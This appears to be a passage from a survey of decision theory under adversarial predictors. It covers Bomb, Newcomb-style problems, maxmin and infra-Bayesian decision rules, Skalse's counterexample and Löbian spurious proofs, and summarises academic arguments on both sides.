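Suppose the stranger is one of two excellent predictors, Omega or Omicron. Omega mainly wants money, so it looks for bets that the recipient will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants the recipient to believe something false, so it looks for bets that the recipient will refuse but that will still mislead them. People who accept such offers are probably dealing with Omega, and people who change their minds are probably dealing with Omicron. The recipient should therefore refuse the bet and keep their original opinion, even though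 that opinion makes the bet look good. One reader of the essay pointed out that sufficiently good predictors would foresee this response and never make the offer.

### Bomb

Refusing to pay in the termite letter case costs little, but *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case called Bomb in which sticking to a policy is fatal.

Someone must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated this person to predict which box they would take. Her rule was to put a bomb in the left box if she predicted Right and to put nothing there if she predicted Left. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and planted the bomb. She errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. The person is the last one in the universe and will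 never face another predictor.

Causal and evidential decision theorists take the right box. A functional decision theorist takes the left one, because the predictor's simulation used the same decision procedure. If that procedure leads to taking the left box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw this and planted no bomb.

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which he thinks any plausible decision theory has to satisfy. Under this principle, someone who is certain what each action will lead to should choose the action with the best result. Here one action leads to a painful death and the other costs $100.

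Several people who replied to his essay reject the principle because it also gives bad results in a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone with no money dying in the desert, and will take them to town only if he predicts that they will pay him $1,000 there. Once in town, the hitchhiker knows for certain what will happen if they pay and if they don't, so under Guaranteed Payoffs they should keep the money. But a driver who can foresee this will leave them in the desert.

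The researcher Abram Demski replies that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that applied before the predictor acted. By that standard, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a person who would take the left box does better than one who would take the right. He compares someone who objects after seeing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls it irrational.

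MacAskill thinks this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found they preferred hummus would still have to choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can take new information into account, so the best policy is to choose whichever sandwich the person turns out to prefer. In Bomb, unlike in the sandwich case, the person's policy affects what they are likely to see.

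MacAskill's story also leaves out what the simulated person saw. Another reply considers two possibilities:

- The simulated person saw no bomb. They would naturally take the left box, so a real person who sees a bomb can infer that the predictor made a mistake. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory, then recommends the right box.
- The simulated person saw a bomb. The person choosing then can't tell whether they are real or simulated. If they care only about themselves, they should take the right box, because the choice makes no difference to a simulation that is about to end but could save a real person's life. The argument for the left box assumes that they also care about the other version of themselves.

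*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor ask what the person would do on seeing exactly this bomb.

### How rare must a mistaken bomb be?

The argument for the left box depends on how rarely the predictor makes mistakes. MacAskill doesn't give a dollar value for avoiding death, but suppose, as an illustration, that the person values it at $10 million. A policy of taking the right box costs $100, while a policy of taking the left box has an expected cost of $10 million multiplied by the chance that the predictor mistakenly puts a bomb there. The left-box policy is better only if that chance is below 1 in 100,000.

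One in a trillion trillion is far below this limit, but that figure applies only if the predictor works as described. Suppose a broken predictor would plant a bomb half the time, whatever the person was going to do:

| Chance that the predictor is broken | Average cost of a policy of Left |
|---|---|
| None | Far less than a cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5 |
| 1 in 50,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 |

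A policy of taking the left box therefore makes sense only if the person is more than 99.998% sure that the predictor works. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a stranger who died long ago.

For someone whose policy is to take Left, finding the bomb is also evidence that the predictor is broken. If they had given that a one-in-a-billion chance beforehand, then once they see the bomb, a broken predictor is about 500 trillion times as likely as a rare mistake by a working one. One of MacAskill's readers concludes that the person has probably been misinformed about the predictor and should take the right box. The commitment theory essay similarly warns that anyone who met such a situation in real life should completely rethink their assumptions.

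This doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. With a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor is broken, a policy of taking the left box would have cost only half a cent on average. Someone who judges policies by the earlier probabilities should still take that box, even though they can now be almost certain that the predictor is broken.

Another reader objects that tiny chances of a terrible death distort people's judgement even when no predictor is involved. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 but had a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning them to death. The reader suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. A policy of Left would then be better as long as the probability of a mistaken fine was below 10%, and having to pay the fine under that policy would be much easier to accept.

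### Judging the act or the policy

Critics of functional decision theory judge the act after the person has read the note, whereas its defenders judge the policy that led to the act. Schwarz takes the critics' side in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. A functional decision theorist refuses to pay because blackmailers rarely target people they expect to refuse. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already received the threat: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

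He also questions whether functional decision theorists end up better off. Among people facing blackmail, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Over a lifetime, refusers may do better because they receive fewer threats, but this depends on their surroundings. If someone set out to punish functional decision theorists, people would do better by following a different theory.

Schwarz argues that functional decision theory can also give bad advice when there is no threat. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values being alive, even miserably. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. If he follows the theory, he therefore has children and is miserable, whereas a causal decision theorist would not have them and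 would be happier.

People can become resistant to blackmail without changing their decision theory. Schwarz points out that a proud person who would rather face ruin than give in to a blackmailer has good reason to refuse, even under causal decision theory. MacAskill prefers to judge acts and characters separately. On his view, giving in can be the right act even if it is best to be the kind of person who would refuse.

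The commitment theory essay comes close to this view, though it defends taking the left box. It allows that the choice may be irrational at the time, but justifies it as keeping a commitment that would have been worth making in advance. Critics can agree that it is sometimes worth binding oneself beforehand, so the remaining disagreement is over whether a person who never did so should act as though they had.

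A 2026 comparison with ransomware treats Bomb as a game between two players. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand a ransom. The company can pay and recover the data, or refuse and suffer a much larger loss. The extortionist also loses something if an attack fails, so it first predicts whether the company will pay. A policy of refusing therefore usually protects the company, but occasionally the extortionist wrongly predicts that it will pay, attacks, and the company loses its data.

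Refusing to pay can be a sensible policy here even if predictions are fairly poor. If the ransom is $100,000 and losing the data would cost $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy as long as refusers suffer less than a tenth as many attacks as payers. Real companies also have another reason to refuse, since they may face further attacks. That reason is absent in Bomb, where the person will never meet anyone again. The comparison therefore explains why someone might want to be known as a refuser, but not why they should refuse once the attack has happened. Game theorists have long debated the same question about whether to carry out a threat when doing so no longer benefits the person who made it.

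### When the message states the outcome

A predictor might also tell someone how their choice will turn out. In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow studies messages from an oracle, such as a time traveller, whose knowledge comes from the future events themselves. Gallow argues, against some philosophers, that such messages create no new problem for causal decision theory.

Suppose the oracle announces that a fair coin will land tails. Someone then offers a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. If causal decision theorists used only the coin's 50% chance of landing heads, they would expect to gain $25 and accept the bet, even though they knew they would lose. Gallow thinks they should instead imagine the coin landing tails whether or not they bet, because betting doesn't affect how it lands. They would then refuse the bet.

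In another case, one of two Christmas presents contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. A girl can put a decorative sticker on her own present or her brother's, and the oracle tells her that the present with the sticker will contain the toy. A decision theory proposed by Christopher Hitchcock recommends putting it on her own. Gallow disagrees, because the sticker can't change what is in either present. He imagines a friend who has already looked inside. If the girl had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, the friend would see that she was wasting her money, whichever present held the toy. A friend who had inspected the homeowner's house would likewise see that paying for the termite letter was a waste.

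The oracle's message is harder to interpret when the choice does affect the outcome. Suppose a poor man is about to go into battle and could spend his life savings on armour. His chance of survival is 90% with armour and 10% without it. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He may survive because he buys the armour, so the prediction doesn't show that he would survive without it.

Suppose his life is worth 10 to him and his savings are worth 1. The value of each option then depends on what he is actually going to do:

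| | If he will buy armour | If he won't |
|---|---|---|
| Value of buying | 10 | 9 |
| Value of not buying | 2 | 11 |

If he is going to buy the armour, he will survive with no savings, but going without it would have given him only a 10% chance of survival. If he isn't going to buy it, he will survive and keep his savings, but buying it would have cost him the savings and exposed him to a 10% risk of death. Causal decision theory therefore recommends buying the armour if he thinks there is more than a 20% chance that he will buy it, and going without it otherwise.

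Gallow agrees that advice shouldn't depend on what people expect themselves to do. But causal decision theory already has this problem with ordinary predictors, not just with the oracle. In the Adversarial Offer, for example, each box looks less valuable to buyers the more they expect to take it.

Sometimes a person should act against an oracle's prediction. If the oracle tells someone that they will take $1 when they could have $100, they should still take the $100. Taking $1 isn't inevitable, even if they know the oracle is usually right. The prediction could also be self-fulfilling if it made the person give up deliberating.

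Reuben Stern describes a smoker's version, in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. The oracle tells someone that their lungs will blacken, and Stern thinks they may as well smoke. Gallow also assumes that almost nothing except smoking blackens lungs, and argues that the person should not smoke. If they do, the prophecy will probably come true because of their choice, and they may die of cancer. If they don't, they will have good evidence that the oracle was wrong or that they misremembered the prophecy, and their lungs will probably stay healthy.

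## Worst-case decision rules and the predictors that defeat them

Some advice about messages from predictors depends on probabilities that few people could estimate, such as the chance that a stranger's letter is genuine. A decision-maker who can't settle on one probability can apply the minimax rule to a set of them.

### Choosing for the worst probability in a set

Economists call this approach maxmin expected utility, and Gilboa and Schmeidler set out its foundations in 1989. If C is the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker considers possible, the value of an action is

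minimum over P in C of E_P[utility of the action]

and the decision-maker picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose the boatyard owner knows only that the chance of a storm is between 5% and 60%. Leaving the boats out has an expected cost of up to 60, so the owner pays 20 to protect them. If the true chance is 5%, the owner pays 20 every day to avoid an expected loss of 5. The decision depends only on the top of the range. The owner would still protect the boats if the range were 5% to 21%, and a forecast can change the decision only if it lowers the top to 20% or less.

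The extra cost of 15 a day is reasonable if high storm risks are plausible. If the chance of a storm is either 5% or 60%, protecting the boats costs less on average unless the owner is more than 73% sure that it is 5%. An owner who can estimate that probability can compare average costs directly and doesn't need the worst-case rule.

The rule also explains a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a version with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Each bet pays 10.

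| Bet | Chance of winning | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

In Ellsberg's pattern, people prefer "black" to "red" but prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". No single probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse. Someone who follows the maxmin rule will have both preferences.

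Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that people choose as though they follow this rule if and only if their preferences meet a short list of conditions. One of these, uncertainty aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, a bet on red and a bet on yellow are each worth nothing in the worst case, but tossing a coin to choose between them gives a one-in-three chance of winning whatever the ratio of red to yellow.

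### When a message makes a cautious user worse off

A predictor can harm a user who follows the maxmin rule even if it never outputs anything false. Suppose storms come on 10% of days, and a new predictor shows a red or green light each morning. The user has no idea how often each colour appears or how it relates to storms.

Without the light, the owner would leave the boats out and pay 10 a day on average. After either a red or a green light, the chance of a storm could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the owner protects the boats and pays 20. The predictor therefore doubles the owner's costs, and the owner would pay up to 10 a day not to see it.

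Statisticians call this widening of the range dilation. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, illustrate it with a doctor who learns a patient's address but doesn't know how disease varies between neighbourhoods. They prove that if a user knows the overall rate of an event but not how the event relates to the message, ignoring the message gives the best worst-case result.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the conflict by imagining a bookie who picks the worst probabilities in the set. If the bookie has to choose before the light comes on, they can't make storms certain on both red and green days, because only 10% of days have storms, so the owner should ignore the light. If the bookie chooses after seeing the colour, they can make a storm certain whichever colour it is, so the owner should protect the boats.

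The conflict disappears if the set of probabilities is rectangular, meaning that it includes every combination of how often each message might appear and how likely a storm might be after each one. But if a rectangular set allows a storm to be certain after red and allows a storm to be certain after green, it must also allow a storm every day. The owner could therefore be consistent only by discarding the one fact they knew, that storms come on one day in ten.

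### Abandoned plans and refused information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that people who noticed themselves behaving like this would be embarrassed and should give up the preferences that cause it. Suppose someone can have the "black or yellow" bet for free, or pay a small fee to play a different game in which they win 10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they learn this and then bet on black or red.

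The best plan is to pay the fee and bet on red, which amounts to betting on "red or yellow". But once they learn that the ball isn't yellow, the chance that it is black lies between 1/3 and 1. Black now has the better worst case, so they switch their bet to black. They end up with the "black or yellow" bet, which they could have had without paying the fee.

Someone who foresees the switch will want to choose their bet before learning whether the ball is yellow, and would give up as much as 3.33 to do so.

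They could instead resolve to stick to their original plan, but then money they have already spent affects what they do next. Suppose a player can bet on black or red for free, and can pay 3 in advance to win 10 if the ball is yellow. Someone who pays should plan to bet on red, and someone who doesn't should plan to bet on black. If both then learn that the ball isn't yellow, they face the same choice with the same information but bet differently.

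Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that refusing information can be sensible. Learning about the ball takes away the person's ability to commit to red, and here that commitment is worth more than the information. If people could bind themselves to a plan, information would never make them worse off, because they could always plan to ignore it. Siniscalchi accepts that a theory of ambiguity can't allow every attitude to ambiguity while also having people keep to their plans and judge each choice only by what can still happen.

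Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the supposed inconsistency often comes from misdescribing what people planned for. An investor waiting for drug trial results might expect a full report, a partial one or none. Her early preference covers all these possibilities, so it needn't match what she would choose after a particular partial report. Hill shows that on this view people refuse information only if accepting it would compromise other information they expected. This defence helps the investor more than the boatyard owner, who knows exactly which messages can arrive. In such cases, Hill's version of consistency requires a rectangular set.

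Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices because they wrongly apply a habit to an urn that nobody can tamper with. The habit serves them well when an opponent can manipulate the odds, so the criticism is weakest when the predictor may be adversarial. An owner who can make a binding plan should still decide in advance what to do after each message, because ignoring the lights caps the average cost at 10 a day.

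### Infra-Bayesianism

A set of probabilities is also useful when the truth is too complicated to describe. Bayesian learning can go badly wrong if the truth isn't among the learner's hypotheses, as with the news reader who became certain of the wrong answer. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained that an agent must be more complex than any of its hypotheses, because it has to work with all of them, so none of them can fully describe a world that includes the agent. The same difficulty arises if the world contains predictors at least as complex as the agent.

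Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for such agents, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A hypothesis in this theory can be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, one hypothesis might be that at least 5% of days have storms, with no claim about which days.

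Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the theory's basic objects and build a simple agent that uses them. An affine measure, or a-measure, consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. It gives a policy the value

λ × E_μ[payoff] + b

An infradistribution is a set of a-measures, and a policy's value is the lowest value it has under any of them. If the agent has reason to assign probabilities to its hypotheses, it averages over them as a Bayesian would. Otherwise, it puts them in one set and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

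The offset helps the agent keep to its plans. When an observation rules out some possibilities, a Bayesian discards them, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds their expected payoff to the offset. Suppose the boatyard's light is red, and the owner's plan is to leave the boats out on green days. Any distribution with more storms on red days has fewer on green days, and the offset reflects this. Leaving the boats out on both red and green days costs 10 on average under every distribution. Protecting them on red days could raise the average to 28, if 90% of days are red and storms come only on green ones. The owner therefore ignores the light, as planned. If there is only one a-measure, the method gives the same results as Bayes' rule.

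### How an infra-Bayesian agent treats predictors

The payoffs in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can depend on the agent's whole policy, including what a predictor would foresee the agent doing. Aryal and colleagues tested this on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is α, always taking only the opaque box earns an average of 10α dollars, and always taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). The agent took only the opaque box when α was above 55% and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy at those accuracies.

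This experiment provides little evidence about worst-case reasoning, because the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. An evidential decision theorist would make the same choices.

Kosoy and Appel's original theory handles perfect predictors in a stranger way. The agent considers one environment for each possible prediction, and treats any environment where the prediction is wrong as infinitely good. The worst case is then always one where the prediction was right. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. One objection is that this is just evidential decision theory with the chance of a wrong prediction set to zero.

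### What the theory guarantees and what it costs

The main guarantee applies to sets of hypotheses that an agent can learn. If the true environment fits one of these hypotheses, a patient enough agent will earn, on average, at least about as much as the best policy guarantees under that hypothesis. Learning may be impossible if an early mistake does permanent damage, as with the harbour inspector who imposes fines forever. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) derives limits on regret for agents with imprecise beliefs of this kind.

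Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious in a game with two actions, one of which earns a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the action that usually earns a reward also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents did.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
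|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with accurate odds when most worlds were risky, and far better than one with the wrong odds. When most worlds were safe, its regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian with accurate odds.

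The losses can also continue indefinitely. In another test, an unknown process sets the chance of a reward in each round, between 30% and 70% for action A and between 40% and 80% for action B. The agent always chooses B, which guarantees at least a 40% chance, even if A keeps doing better. Its regret can therefore grow by up to 0.3 in every round. Aryal and colleagues defend this choice because an adversary could be making A look attractive as a trap.

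### Fair and unfair problems

No decision theory does best in every problem, because someone could fine everyone who follows theory X and reward everyone who follows theory Y. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider such a fine much less serious than the Adversarial Offer, because the people fined could not have avoided it, while causal decision theorists could have kept the money they lose in the offer.

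The usual solution is to judge decision theories only on fair problems, in which payoffs depend on how people behave and not on how they reach their decisions. People disagree about whether predicted behaviour counts as behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does, so they consider Newcomb's problem fair. Causal decision theorists can reply with the example of a rule that always picks the first option in alphabetical order. The rule does badly in most problems but very well when a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it, and nobody would take that success as a reason to adopt it.

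*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) describes a problem that is hard to dismiss as unfair on either view. Someone must take one of two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if theory X permits taking it, and otherwise contains $2,000. The person knows all this.

| What theory X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | Someone else could get |
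|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clear box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | Empty | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever decision theory X recommends in this problem, following it doesn't guarantee the best result. Amending X doesn't help, because the amended theory has its own version of the problem. Everyone who faces a given version finds the same boxes and gets the same payoff for the same action. Whoever fills the boxes only has to work out what X permits, and doesn't need to predict the decision-maker or know which theory they follow.

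Skalse considers two replies. The first is that followers of X face a different problem from everyone else, because knowing their own theory gives them different evidence about what they will do. But people who can predict their own choices in Newcomb's problem also have different evidence, so this reply would rule out many comparisons that decision theorists make there. The second is that X is right to recommend the clear box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But then it would be rational for followers of X to take the clear box and for other people to take the opaque one, and it is unclear how the rational choice could depend on a person's theory.

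Skalse's result shows that no theory can meet the very demanding benchmark of never being outperformed. It doesn't show that every theory leads to a loss. For example, if X permits only the clear box, its followers always leave with $1,000.

### The Unexpected Clanging

Some predictors can make it impossible for a person to hold a correct belief, even if the person has no decision to make. In the online essay *The Unexpected Clanging*, a toy monkey with a cymbal is in one of two boxes, and a person has an hour to estimate the probability that it is in the first box. A simulator has already worked out what their final estimate will be and set the true probability to half of it. If the final estimate is zero, or if the person doesn't form one, the monkey is definitely in the first box.

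| Final estimate | True probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% |

No estimate is correct, because the rule jumps at 0%, the only point where half the estimate would equal the estimate. If the rule had no jumps, at least one estimate would have to be correct, by the same argument Simon used for public forecasts.

One reader of the essay points out that the person can still be almost right. An estimate of 1% is wrong by only half a percentage point, and smaller estimates are even closer. But a simulator could use a harsher rule that makes every estimate wrong by at least 50 percentage points, as Hart's rainmaker does against a forecaster who doesn't randomise.

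Another reader suggests hiding some thoughts from the simulator. If the simulator responds only to an official estimate, the person can set that estimate at 1% and privately conclude that the true probability is 0.5%. This doesn't work in the original story, where the simulator copies the person's entire deliberation.

A physicist who read the essay proposes using a quantum random number generator to choose a box a few tens of nanoseconds before the deadline. Under the known laws of physics, no simulator could predict the result. If the generator gives each of the two boxes an even chance, the person will name the right one half the time, whatever the simulator does. The simulator then can't make them wrong every time, but they still don't know where the monkey is.

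### A valid proof that leads to the wrong choice

A predictor's advice can be unsafe even after an agent has checked its reasoning. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that gets 5 if it takes action 1 and 10 if it takes any other action. A second program, the proof searcher, can give the agent a proof that a particular action is best. If the proof is valid, the agent takes that action; otherwise, it works out what to do on its own.

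A malicious searcher looks for a proof of the following statement, S: "If the agent takes action 1, it gets 5, and if it takes any other action, it gets at most 5." The second half seems false, but the searcher can find a valid proof of S:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The searcher will find the proof and give it to the agent.
2. The agent will confirm that the proof is valid, take action 1 and get 5.
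3. S will then be true. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false, and the agent didn't take any other action.
4. The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove that if S has a proof, S is true.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. So S has a proof, and the agent settles for 5.

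Rechecking the proof won't help, because it contains no mistake. The proof establishes a statement that is true only because the agent won't take another action, and the agent wrongly treats that statement as evidence of what would happen if it took that action.

This can also happen by accident. Suppose the program that pays out 10 has to run a long calculation first. A proof that action 2 is best must cover the calculation, but the misleading proof can skip it and may be much shorter. An agent that looks for short proofs first could therefore mislead itself.

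*Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses a similar choice, called the five-and-ten problem. People easily take $10 instead of $5, but researchers don't yet understand what people do that such agents don't. If the agent occasionally acted at random, this particular proof would fail at step 3, because the agent might take action 2 and get 10 even after accepting the proof. However, *Embedded Agency* warns that agents that learn from random exploration still get some problems wrong.

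### What randomising, secrecy and refusing to listen can repair

Randomising helps when the predictor can do harm only by guessing the choice and must commit before the random draw. That is how a forecaster stays calibrated against a hostile rainmaker, and how a buyer could profit from the Adversarial Offer. It doesn't help if the predictor sees the draw first or punishes randomising. In Skalse's problem, the opaque box is empty if the agent's theory permits any chance of taking it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) also rejects the idea that rational agents must randomise to minimise regret, because minimising regret can mean minimising the rewards they actually receive.

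Secrecy helps if the predictor needs something the decision-maker can hide, such as a private estimate or a program's code. It doesn't help against a simulator that already has a complete copy of the decision-maker, or in Skalse's problem, where the boxes depend on a theory anyone can study.

Ignoring a predictor works when it can do harm only through its messages. The boatyard owner can ignore the coloured lights, and an agent can reject proofs from outsiders, although it still has to guard against misleading proofs of its own. But ignoring a predictor doesn't stop it from changing the world directly. In the Unexpected Clanging, someone who forms no estimate still triggers the rule that puts the monkey in the first box.

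None of these remedies protects the boatyard owner from the harbour inspector, who already knows the odds of any random choice the owner makes. The owner would need a cap on the fines or a right of appeal, which no decision rule can provide.
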